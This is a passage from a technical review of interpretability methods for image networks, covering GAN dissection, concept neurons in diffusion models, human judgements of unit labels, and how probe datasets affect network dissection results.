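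All these figures depend on the segmentation model. If ablation turned a tree into a green smear that the model no longer marked, the tree would count as removed. The model was trained on real photographs and can mislabel distorted images. When Bau and colleagues dissected an older GAN that produced poor bedrooms, some units got labels such as "sky", "ground" and "building". These labels disappeared when the researchers left out the units most active on unrealistic images. For a Progressive GAN, human raters accepted most of the labels they checked.

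### Finding a set of units that work together

Bau and colleagues found that objects tend to depend on more than one unit, so they looked for sets of units with a high ACE. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to choose 20 units from 512, which rules out testing every set. Instead, they gave each unit a weight, α, between 0 and 1, that determines how strongly the intervention changes it:

$$x'_a = f((1-\alpha) \odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}}) \qquad x'_i = f(\alpha \odot k + (1-\alpha) \odot r_P,\; r_{\overline{P}})$$

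The symbol ⊙ means that each unit's values are multiplied by that unit's own weight. If a unit has an activation of 6, a k of 10 and an α of 0.25, partial ablation lowers its activation to 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. Partial insertion raises it to 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. Because the weights can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust them to find

$$\alpha^* = \arg\min_\alpha \left(-\delta_{\alpha \to c} + \lambda \|\alpha\|_2\right)$$

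The first term rewards a large causal effect, the second penalises large weights to keep the set of units small, and λ sets their balance. The search starts with each unit's weight proportional to its IoU for the object. Most positions are uninformative for a rare object such as a door, so half of the training positions are places where the object is present, and half are places where it is absent but would appear if all the units were set to k. After the search, Bau and colleagues keep the 20 units with the largest weights.

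In a test on church scenes, switching off the units chosen by this search removed more trees than switching off the same number of units with the highest IoU for "tree". Some advantage was likely, because the search optimises the causal effect that the test measures. The result still shows that the units that best match an object aren't always the ones that contribute most to producing it.

IoU is still a useful guide. In 2020, Bau and colleagues chose units by IoU alone. Removing the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees, 4% of layer4 in the church generator, reduced the number of tree pixels by 53.3% across 10,000 images.

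### Objects that disappear and objects that only shrink

Removing the tree units left the buildings in the church scenes unchanged. Where a tree had stood in front of a building, the new picture showed walls and windows. Bau and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the generator computes more of the scene than it shows, including details hidden behind trees. But the layers after layer4 run after the tree signal has been removed, so they may instead construct the wall from the surrounding parts of the building, and the ablation can't distinguish between these explanations.

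The 2018 study switched off 20 units for each of five kinds of object in generated images of conference rooms. Most of the pixels showing people, curtains and windows disappeared, while tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely vanished. Results also varied by scene. Windows were as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables and chairs were from conference rooms, and in some scenes similar-looking objects such as paintings replaced the windows.

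Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove if it is nearly always present in the training photographs. Chairs are almost essential to a conference room, and building codes require windows in bedrooms, so the generator may not have learned to make these scenes without these objects. Alternatively, some objects may depend on more than 20 units. In layer4 of the living-room generator, 65 units matched sofas, so removing 20 would leave most of those units active. Repeating the experiment with larger sets of units would help distinguish between these explanations, although removing more units could also damage the rest of the picture.

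A single unit is often not enough to account for a concept, as window unit 314 in the 2020 kitchen generator shows. A cut-off on its highest activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a generated kitchen would have a large window (one filling more than 5% of the image). But the generator often produced large windows while unit 314 was inactive, so other units can probably produce them too.

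### Doors on walls but not in the sky

Insertion can show how an object depends on its surroundings. Bau and colleagues set 20 door units in the church generator to their average value for doors at a single position in layer4. When that position was on a building, a door often appeared, and its size, style and angle suited the wall. Places with bricks or an existing window worked especially well. The same values produced no door in the sky or on a tree.

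The 2020 study repeated the door experiment at every map position in 10,000 images. It chose the door units by IoU and set each one to its activation threshold instead of its average value for doors. The result was similar, so it doesn't depend on one way of choosing units or values.

To find out what happens to the door signal, Bau and colleagues measured how much each later layer changed relative to its usual activity. The change grew until layer 12. It was larger near buildings than near trees or sky, so the later layers must process the same signal differently depending on its surroundings. In 2018, they said they couldn't yet explain how.

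A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. Suppose a later unit adds a door signal to a wall signal, subtracts 7 and replaces negative results with zero. On a wall, a door signal of 5 and a wall signal of 4 give 5 + 4 − 7 = 2, so the unit is active. In the sky, the wall signal is 0, so the same door signal gives 5 + 0 − 7 = −2. The unit then outputs 0 and does not pass the door signal on.

In the 2020 paper, Bau and colleagues conclude that the generator has learned a structure that prevents nonsensical combinations such as a door in the sky. However, they reported in 2018 that setting all the units at a position to their door values tends to produce a door. This suggests that the later layers depend on both the 20 door units and some context from the other 492 units at the position.

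### Artifact units

Some units are linked to visible defects, called artifacts. To find these units, Bau and colleagues looked at the ten images, out of 1,000, that activated each unit most. In about ten minutes, they picked 20 artifact units out of the 512 in layer4. They then removed those units and compared the resulting images with the originals.

They measured image quality with Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) and human judgements. FID compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones by the statistics of their activations in a separate network, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. For the human judgements, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk chose the more realistic of two images, making 20,000 judgements for 1,000 images per method. In *On the Units of GANs*, a written record of a talk about the same work, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) give different figures without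 explaining the difference.

| | FID (2018) | Preferred to original (2018) | FID (2019) | Preferred to original (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 43.16 | | 52.87 | |
| 20 artifact units removed | 27.14 | 72.4% | 32.11 | 79.0% |
| 20 random units removed | 43.17 | 49.9% | 52.27 | 50.8% |

Removing 20 artifact units lowers FID by 37% in one version and 39% in the other. Removing 20 random units makes almost no difference, so the improvement depends on which units are removed. However, Bau and colleagues calculated FID on images that strongly activated the artifact units, which are the images most likely to have defects. The gain over all of a generator's images would probably be smaller.

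Bau and colleagues also tried to find artifact units automatically. For each unit, they took the 10,000 images out of 200,000 that activated it most and calculated their FID. Ten of the 20 units with the worst FID were also among the 20 they had picked by eye.

Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found this criterion unreliable. In a church generator, the unit with the fifth-worst FID was most active on pictures that looked natural. They returned to matching units with masks, using defects as the concept. They labelled 2,000 generated images as normal or defective, trained a classifier on them, and used Grad-CAM, a visualisation method, to mark the regions that most influenced the classifier's decision. A unit's defect score was the average IoU between these regions and the unit's active area.

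Removing the 20 units with the highest defect scores corrected some defects, such as a shadow, but not others, such as faulty textures. Tousi and colleagues found that each type of defect was linked to several units. Removing 15 units they had hand-picked for their link to the texture fault corrected it. Removing more units reduced the defects but also degraded the trees and buildings.

They therefore weakened units over several layers instead of setting them to zero in one:

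$$h \leftarrow \lambda(1 - DS)\,h$$

Here h is a unit's activation, DS is its defect score on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.9. If a unit has a score of 0.5, an activation of 10 drops to 4.5. Tousi and colleagues applied this formula to the worst 20% of units in each layer up to the sixth. On defective pictures of churches, bedrooms and faces, it gave a better FID than the other methods they tested, including removing units by their FID. In *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units* (2021), Jeong, Han and Choi later detected and corrected defects without labelled examples.

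### From painting tools to rewritten generators

In 2020, Bau and colleagues built a painting tool from these interventions. The user chooses a concept, such as "dome", and brushes it onto a generated picture. In the brushed area, the tool switches on the 20 units with the highest IoU for that concept, or sets them to zero if the user is erasing. In one example, a user replaced a church's steeple with a dome, and the generator filled in the details.

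Real photographs are harder to edit because a generator usually can't reproduce one exactly, and the pixels it adds may not match the rest of the photograph. *Semantic Photo Manipulation with a Generative Image Prior* (2020) addresses both problems by adapting the generator to each photograph. The user can then add objects, remove them or change their appearance.

A generator can't reproduce some photographs partly because it never draws certain things. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) compares how much of each object a segmentation model finds in the training photographs and in the generated images. A church generator left out people, cars and fences. To find such omissions in a single photograph, the paper searches for activations of one layer that would recreate it, then checks what the result is missing. This complements dissection, which can describe only the objects a generator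 produces.

Switching units on or off changes one picture at a time and leaves the network's weights as they were. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) introduces a method that changes the weights. According to *Active Divergence with Generative Deep Learning* (2021), the user edits one generated image by copying and pasting, and the method adjusts the weights so that the change appears in all the generator's images.

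In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs via Correlation Analysis for Controllable Concept Manipulation*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2020) looked for controls in a GAN's input rather than in its activation maps. They changed the 100 random input numbers of a GAN that generated small pictures of clothing, and used a classifier to measure how each change affected the type of garment. Only a few of the inputs strongly affected any one type. The researchers identified these inputs in two ways, by changing them one at a time and by optimising weights for all of them together. The two methods agreed on 75% of the inputs on average, with a range of 40% to 100% between types.

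In StyleGAN, a later family of generators, a separate network turns the random input into style values, which rescale each unit's activation map throughout the generator. *StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) presents a method for finding the channels whose style values control how a particular region of the picture looks. Changing these values disturbed other attributes less than making changes in the two spaces researchers had usually used to control StyleGAN, so a single channel can sometimes be a good control. But changing how a region looks is a more modest edit than adding or removing a whole object, which required changing sets of units in the Progressive GANs.

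### Diffusion models

Diffusion models have since largely replaced GANs in systems that generate images from text. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it over many steps, running the same network at each step, so a unit has a different activation map every time. *DreamReader* (2026) points out that the image also depends on a text encoder, a decoder and a guidance mechanism, and that most interpretability research examines only one of these components at a time.

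Nobody appears to have scored every unit of a diffusion model against concept masks and then switched the matching units off and on. Researchers have used parts of this procedure separately, usually on something other than single units.

*ConceptAttention* (2025) still compares maps with human-labeled masks, scoring them by mean IoU. It makes a map for each named concept from the outputs of a diffusion transformer's attention layers. The maps combine information from whole layers, so they don't show what any single unit does. *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) is closer to GAN dissection because it disrupts a few channels with unusually large activations to see how the images change. It also uses these activations to make masks, which it scores by IoU. But the masks only separate the main subject from the background, so the channels don't get concept labels.

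Other studies intervene without comparing masks. *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) ranks the attention heads of a diffusion transformer by their sensitivity to a concept. The model has 1,368 heads, 24 in each of 57 blocks. Inhibiting the top 5%, about 68 heads, was enough to remove an unwanted concept from the image. *Where and How to Perturb* (2025) found that some single heads could strengthen a visual quality such as darkness or shadow, and that using several heads together combined their effects.

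In this research, the term "concept neuron" often means something other than a unit. *Cones* (2023) looks for concept neurons among the parameters of attention layers. *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* (2026) counts a parameter as a concept neuron if changing it measurably affects how well the image fits the concept's name. A single parameter has no activation map, so it can't be compared with a mask.

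These neurons are rarely specific to one concept. *Continual Personalization for Diffusion Models* (2025) found a large overlap between the neurons selected for different prompts and had to exclude the shared ones. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) located units for 40 concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared the sets by Jaccard similarity, which is IoU applied to units instead of pixels. The similarity reached 0.71 even for some concepts from different categories. At that level, two concepts with 100 units each would share about 83. Setting one concept's units to zero could damage the other, so the study recommends adjusting their weights instead.

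*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) raises a related doubt. Halving the weights in the model's cross-attention layers, which connect the text to the image, barely changed the cats it generated, but slightly rotating those weights clearly changed the cats. The paper concludes that the direction of a neuron's weights matters more than their size. However, this was a toy experiment on one concept, and halving all the weights is very different from removing a few units.

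*Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) argues that single neurons respond to too many different concepts for one concept to be removed precisely, and uses sparse autoencoder features instead. These features are now the closest equivalent to the units in GAN dissection. *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that most such features are active in regions with a consistent meaning, such as a face, a hat or a plate of food. The regions matched the finished picture better as the noise was removed. Several features often covered the same region, just as many GAN units matched the same object.

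Researchers can also switch these features on and off. *SAeUron* (2025) uses them to remove concepts, and reports that Surkov and colleagues had already used them for causal interventions in SDXL-Turbo, a fast diffusion model. David Bau was one of Surkov's co-authors.

Features that locate an object well may not be good for removing it. In *Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (2026), the features outlined the target object precisely, but changing their activations could leave artifacts or corrupt the whole image. The results were cleaner when the researchers used the features only to find the object, then replaced the patches of the activation map where it appeared.

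## Human judgements of labelled units

Network dissection labels a unit by counting pixels, so the label can seem wrong to a person looking at the unit. Some researchers have therefore asked people whether they agree with the labels. Others have tested, without using labels, whether people understand a unit well enough to predict what activates it.

### Votes on AlexNet's labels

Zhou and colleagues started with three descriptions of each unit in a scene-trained AlexNet, written by people who had looked at the image patches that activated it most strongly. The researchers kept the most common description or, if the three disagreed, the one whose writer was most confident. Raters on Mechanical Turk then judged whether this description was valid. The units that passed, including 194 of the 256 in conv5, counted as interpretable.

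For each interpretable unit, raters saw a word or short phrase and 15 images with the active patches highlighted. They voted yes or no on whether the phrase described most of the patches. Some phrases were human descriptions and others were dissection labels, and the raters didn't know which were which.

| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes votes for human descriptions | 82% | 76% | 83% | 82% | 91% |
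| Yes votes for dissection labels | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

Dissection labels got their highest share of yes votes in conv5 and their lowest in conv1, where most votes were no. In conv5, they did especially poorly on texture units, with 39% yes votes compared with 96% for human descriptions. On object units, they got 75% compared with 90%. They did better than human descriptions only on the 21 scene units, with 86% compared with 81%.

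A unit's dissection label and human description can differ without either being wrong. One conv4 unit had the dissection label "crosswalk" and the human description "horizontal lines", which also fits a crosswalk. Another was labelled "chequered" and described as "windows".

The comparison favours the human descriptions because they had already passed one vote and because their writers, like the raters, had looked at the patches that activated the unit most strongly. A dissection label, by contrast, depends on every place in Broden where the unit counts as active.

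The percentages may, however, overstate the quality of the dissection labels for a whole layer, because raters judged labels only for units that already had an accepted human description. This left out 62 of the 256 units in conv5. If raters had judged and rejected all 62 labels, the layer's share of yes votes would have been 54% instead of 71%. On the same assumption, the share for conv1, where 57 of 96 units had an accepted description, would have been 22% instead of 37%.

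### A sofa unit labelled "ceiling"

Bau and colleagues ran a similar check on the 512 units in layer4 of a GAN that generates living rooms. For each unit, they collected five to nine human answers, each describing the highlighted patches in the unit's top images in one or two words. For 201 units, at least half of the answers were the same word, such as "sofa" or "fireplace".

Dissection gave 154 of these 201 units a label with an IoU above 0.05. For 104 of them, the label was the word people had used, and most of the other labels differed only slightly, for example "ottoman" for "sofa" or "painting" for "picture". In a second round, most raters accepted the label for 149 of the 154 units.

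This figure is much higher than the 71% for AlexNet, but the two measure different things. The GAN study counted the labels that most raters accepted, while the AlexNet study averaged the votes. If three out of four raters accepted each label, the GAN study's measure would give 100% and the AlexNet study's 75%. The GAN study also left out labels with low scores.

People rejected the five labels because they and dissection relied on different evidence. People called one unit "sofa" because sofas were highlighted in most of its 20 strongest images. Dissection used 1,000 images, in which most of the area where the unit was active was ceiling, and chose "ceiling". Each label correctly describes part of the unit's behaviour.

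The other 47 units had a clear human name but no confident label. One of them, unit 11, consistently responded to letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some images. People noticed this easily, but the segmentation model had no concept for such a shape, so no label could fit well.

Neither study shows whether people generally understand units with high scores, because both started with units that people could already describe. Dissection may also have given confident labels to some of the 311 generator units that had no agreed name. To find out, researchers would need to choose units by IoU and then ask people what each unit responds to.

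### Predicting a unit's response

People can approve a unit's label without understanding the unit. Someone shown 15 pictures of dogs might accept "dog", "pet" or "animal" as the label. Asking people to predict how the unit will respond to an image is a stricter test because their answers can be checked against its actual activations.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used a prediction task with no labels. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated it more. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

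The study covered nine networks: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt, three versions of ResNet-50 and two vision transformers. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed attention checks. These included trials with obvious answers and minimum and maximum response times. For each network, 30 people judged each of 84 randomly chosen units.

When the example images were real photographs, participants were right about 80% of the time for every network. Most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant, and participants did slightly worse with the newer ConvNeXt and vision transformers than with GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. For the convolutional networks, the researchers also tried synthetic images optimised to activate a unit as strongly as possible, but these helped participants less than photographs did.

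Participants can make a correct prediction without knowing exactly what activates a unit. If a unit responds to feathers, the photographs that activate it most will mostly show birds, so participants who think it responds to beaks will still tend to choose the right image. People might also be able to predict a unit's response to a pattern that has no name, even if dissection can't label the unit.

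### Replacing people with a similarity model

The 2023 study estimates that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaces the participants with DreamSim, a model trained to predict how similar two images look to people.

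Suppose the strongly activating new image has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.40 to the weak ones, a difference of 0.20. For the weakly activating image, the similarities are 0.45 and 0.50, a difference of −0.05. The first image fits the strong examples better by 0.20 − (−0.05) = 0.25. A sigmoid turns this margin into a probability of choosing correctly:

$$p = \sigma(\alpha(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-))$$

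Here Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the two differences, and α controls how quickly the probability rises with the margin. If α is 6, for example, p is 0.82. The unit's Machine Interpretability Score is the average of p over 20 such tasks.

The scores correlated at 0.98 with human results for whole networks and at 0.80 for single units. The second figure is close to the estimated maximum, which is only 0.82 because 30 answers per unit give a rough measure of human accuracy. Zimmermann and colleagues also used the score to choose untested units, taking the 42 highest and 42 lowest in both GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. In a new experiment with 236 people, the high-scoring units were easier than randomly chosen ones, and the low-scoring units were harder.

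Across more than 70 million machine-scored units in 835 networks, more accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units. This result depends on the machine score being valid for networks that people never tested.

In the user studies for *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, computed measures of a unit's example images often did better than the human participants. For *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, four people and two AI models rated images generated for 100 sparse autoencoder features. The people and both AI models gave the highest scores to the same generation method.

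### Guessing by elimination

People can sometimes pass the two-choice test without knowing what a unit responds to. If the weak examples all show corn and one of the new images does too, the other image is probably the answer. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the strong examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal little about what activates it.

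Participants were still right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. In the original experiment, the ResNet-50 scored 83% and the transformer 80%. After subtracting these new baselines, the transformer scores higher, with about 26 points to the ResNet-50's 23. Subtracting the baseline may be too strict, since knowing what doesn't activate a unit is also a form of understanding. But the control shows that small differences between networks on this test are unreliable. The Machine Interpretability Score has the same problem because it also uses the weak examples.

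Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong image. Participants saw images that strongly activated a feature, with heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image or described it in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the results don't apply directly to single units.

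| Vision transformer | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, base size | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest scores for both pointing and agreement. Confidence is therefore a poor guide to which network people understand best, but it can still help predict whether a single answer is right. In the 2023 study, people were right more often when they were more confident for almost all networks, at least when the examples were photographs.

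Networks whose features were active in small, well-defined regions had higher pointing scores, with a correlation of 0.91 across only six networks.

Colin and colleagues also criticise network dissection for treating a match with a concept as the same thing as interpretability. Their evidence is indirect. They compared whole networks and found that networks were more interpretable when they agreed more with people about broad similarities, such as between a buffalo and a spider, but not when they agreed more about fine visual ones. They didn't compare the IoU of single units with how well people understood those units.

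### Beyond the strongest activations

Most of these experiments show people only a tiny part of a unit's activation range. In the standard two-choice test, a unit's strongly activating images come from roughly its top 200 of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs.

The 2023 study made the test harder for units from two ResNet-50s by keeping the same examples but choosing new images with less extreme activations, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply with photographs as examples and fell almost to chance with synthetic ones. It dropped further at the 95th percentile, and the units that were easiest in the original test weren't always easy in the harder ones. The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, so there was no sign that the new images belonged to a separate group. People who can recognise the images that activate a unit most strongly may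 therefore know little about how it usually behaves.

The same limitation affects votes on labels, since an overly broad label still fits all the top images. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, instead asked workers to mark which images showed the labelled concept, without telling them how active the unit was. They then correlated these marks with the unit's activations. An overly broad label scores poorly because many of the marked images don't activate the unit.

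Marking every image in ImageNet's validation set would cost about $600 per label. The researchers reduced this to $0.72 by using only 90 images per label. They favoured images that seemed likely to show the concept and activate the unit, and corrected for this choice in the calculation.

Workers' mistakes were a bigger problem, because they were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 images, a worker with that error rate would correctly mark about 44 and wrongly mark about 6,500. The researchers therefore treated each mark as evidence rather than fact. If a concept has a 1% chance of appearing in an image and two workers both mark it, the probability that it is really there is

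$$\frac{0.87^2 \times 0.01}{0.87^2 \times 0.01 + 0.13^2 \times 0.99} = 0.31$$

They tested five labelling methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Under this 1% starting assumption, average correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.18 for the ResNet-50 and from 0.07 to 0.15 for the transformer. Errors that remained in the marks may partly explain these low correlations. The weighted-sum method of Oikarinen and Weng, which takes a unit's full range of activations into account, produced the best labels when restricted to one concept. Two methods that use language models to write labels did no better overall than simpler ones, perhaps because they describe only the strongest activations.

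Network dissection wasn't among the five methods because it had done poorly in the automated SigLIP test used to choose them. Its correlation for the transformer was only 0.03. Oikarinen and colleagues note that it might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained to classify scenes, which suit Broden's concepts better.

In a small user study in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants named a sparse autoencoder feature from five examples that strongly activated it, then predicted how active it would be in 16 parts of each of ten images, half of them chosen at random. The study began with 21 people and covered only two features, one for bare branches and one for water, which took participants 25 minutes on average. The researchers excluded people whose descriptions of both features were missing or very vague. As in the AlexNet study, this removed cases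 where people may not have understood what they saw.

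## How the labelled images and vocabulary shape the result

Network dissection counts a unit as interpretable only if someone has already labelled its concept, which is why the letterboxing unit in the living-room generator got no confident label. The number of detectors found in a layer therefore depends on the probe dataset as well as the network.

### What a probe dataset can get wrong

Broden may lack the concept a unit responds to. It has 11 colours and 47 textures, a short list for a network's first layer, where units respond to little else. Bau and colleagues say these concepts describe only a minority of AlexNet's conv1 units well, which explains why raters rejected most of the labels there.

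A concept can also have too few examples, or too many. In Broden, the average scene has 38 images and the average colour has 59,250. Every unit is active at 0.5% of positions, which across 63,305 images adds up to the area of 317 whole images. Even if a unit were active all over the 38 images of one scene, 88% of its active area would be in other images. Any of that area in images of other scenes lowers its score. Colours have the opposite problem, as in the Net2Vec comparison. The average colour covers so much of the images that even a unit active only on that colour can barely pass the 0.04 cut-off.

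The labelled images may also be unrepresentative of a concept. If most of the pictures of bedrooms show a dog on the bed, a unit that detects dogs will overlap with the label "bedroom".

Finally, the images may be unlike the ones the network learned from. Broden has an average of 140 images per texture, and texture pictures make up as much as a tenth of the collection, though a scene classifier rarely meets them in training. These pictures also help set each unit's threshold, so they can affect how it matches other concepts. For example, a unit's activation might reach 9 on windows and 20 on pictures of grids. If the grids alone fill the 0.5% of positions allowed above the threshold, the threshold rises above 9, and the unit counts as inactive on every window.

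### One network, two collections of photographs

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, measured how much the choice of images matters. They took a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, first with 19,733 images from the scene collection ADE20k and then with 10,103 images from Pascal. Both collections have labels for objects and parts, and both are in Broden, much of which came from ADE20k.

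In network dissection, 123 units passed the 0.04 cut-off with both collections. Roughly half of them got very different labels from the two collections (60 according to the main text, 69 according to the appendix). Units that passed with only one collection are also a kind of disagreement, but they are not among the 123.

| Unit | Label from ADE20k | IoU | Label from Pascal | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
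| 318 | computer | 0.079 | TV | 0.251 |
| 435 | runway | 0.071 | airplane | 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table | 0.069 | horse | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | 0.042 | bus | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | 0.193 | TV | 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues count the first two pairs as similar and the other three as very different. The scores differ even where the labels are similar. Unit 318 scores three times as high with Pascal, so IoUs from different probe datasets are not comparable.

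These units may be polysemantic, with each collection revealing a different part of what they respond to. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this explanation because only 7 of the 69 units passed the cut-off for both concepts. But a unit can respond to a concept and still score badly for it if the concept is rare in the images. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images but only 0.5% of the ADE20k images. If horses are similarly rare in ADE20k, a unit that responds to both pool tables and horses would probably fail the test for "horse" there. The result makes polysemanticity less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out.

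The study also tested two methods that don't label units. The simpler one predicts the network's answer from the concepts people have marked in a picture, giving each concept a positive or negative weight. The most important concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstands, goals and ice rinks with ADE20k, but were playthings and roads with Pascal. The explanation for "corn field" changed from fields and plants with ADE20k to tires, sky and dogs with Pascal.

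The other method, TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), trains a linear classifier to recognise a concept from a layer's activations and uses the classifier's weights as the concept's vector, much as Net2Vec does. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the ADE20k and Pascal vectors for each of 32 fairly common concepts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". The cosine similarity between two random directions in a layer of 512 units typically differs from 0 by about 0.04, so most of these pairs point in nearly unrelated directions.

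Two vectors that point in different directions may still recognise the same concept. Suppose units A and B are always active together on rocks. A classifier that uses only A and another that uses only B have a cosine similarity of 0, yet they pick out the same rocks. The ADE20k and Pascal vectors both recognised their concepts well on images from their own collection, with average AUCs of 92% and 88%. Testing each vector on the other collection would show how much the difference in direction matters.

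Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the photographs look like. Bedroom pictures in Pascal tend to show a person or an animal sleeping on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in ADE20k show the whole room. To measure how far each collection differs from the training images, Ramaswamy and colleagues reset the network's final layer and retrained it on that collection to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. It could use everything the network had computed about a picture, so an explanation limited to labelled concepts should usually do worse. They advise choosing probe images that resemble the training images, though they admit that few collections have the necessary labels.

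The experiment changes the images and the vocabulary at the same time, so it can't show how much each contributes. It also covers only one network. Still, half the labels changed, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to say what a particular unit detects.

Text probably has the same problem. Mu and Andreas took their probe sentences from their language network's training corpus. A corpus of news reports or legal documents would contain different words in different combinations, and the same units could get different formulas.

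### Concepts that are harder to learn than the classes

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room from them. Ramaswamy and colleagues doubted this, since that order makes little sense if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms.

To find out, they trained a linear classifier for each Broden concept on the activations of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They scored concepts and scene classes by normalised average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks the right images above the wrong ones, adjusted for how common each concept is. The median score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. On a collection of bird photographs, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

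They then looked at ten random scene classes and the five concepts that mattered most in an explanation of each. Every class had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class itself. For "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, all five were harder:

| Concept | Score |
|---|---|
| toilet | 39.9% |
| shower | 18.8% |
| countertop | 12.6% |
| bathtub | 11.1% |
| screen door | 9.6% |

This comparison puts the concepts at a disadvantage. The scene scores come from a network trained on very many scene photographs, while some of the concept classifiers had little more than ten positive examples. A low score for "screen door" may therefore reflect the shortage of screen doors in the probe dataset rather than a property of the network. Activations from a scene-trained network gave similar results, so the choice of ImageNet does not explain them. A network could also recognise toilets reliably,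 and use that information, only in pictures where they are large and clear.

The result counts more against explanations of whole classes than against labels for units. The activations of a unit labelled "bathtub" have at least some overlap with bathtubs. But the label alone is no reason to think that the network uses bathtubs to recognise a bathroom. Testing that requires ablation.

### How many concepts people can use

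A larger vocabulary would leave fewer concepts missing, but people may not be able to use an explanation with hundreds of concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people on Mechanical Turk to test this. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in a picture, and a program used the ticks to score each of four scene classes. The class with the highest score counted as the participant's prediction of the network's answer. A comparison group saw ten example images for each class instead.

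| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Correct predictions (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | | 60.0% |

The researchers chose pictures for which anyone who recognised the concepts perfectly would always get the right answer, so all the errors came from people missing concepts or seeing ones that weren't there. People took longer with more concepts but were no more accurate. They also did hardly better with concepts than with examples, given that individual scores varied by more than 20 points around each average.

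When participants chose how long an explanation should be, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% wanted 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use at most 32 concepts, and contrast this with the 1,197 in network dissection. The contrast is a little unfair, because network dissection searches 1,197 concepts but gives each unit only one, so nobody has to check the rest. The limit matters for methods that describe a prediction as a long weighted sum of concepts, but it isn't a reason to keep network dissection's vocabulary small.

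### Letting the user choose the concepts

An open-vocabulary segmentation model outlines whatever concepts a user names, including ones that had no masks in its training data. In a November 2025 paper, La Rosa and Gilpin used such a model, CAT-Seg, to produce the masks for logical formulas of up to three concepts. They compared its masks with human-made ones and with those of a closed-vocabulary model, which can outline only the categories it was trained on.

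They first tested the 512 units of a ResNet-18 scene classifier on ADE20k, dividing each unit's activations into five ranges as in their earlier work. In the strongest range, the average IoU was 0.070 with human masks, 0.065 with closed-vocabulary masks and 0.079 with open-vocabulary masks. In the weakest range, the three were within 0.01 of each other. The model's masks therefore fit the units about as well as human masks do. But each average uses a different set of masks, so similar averages don't mean the units got the same labels.

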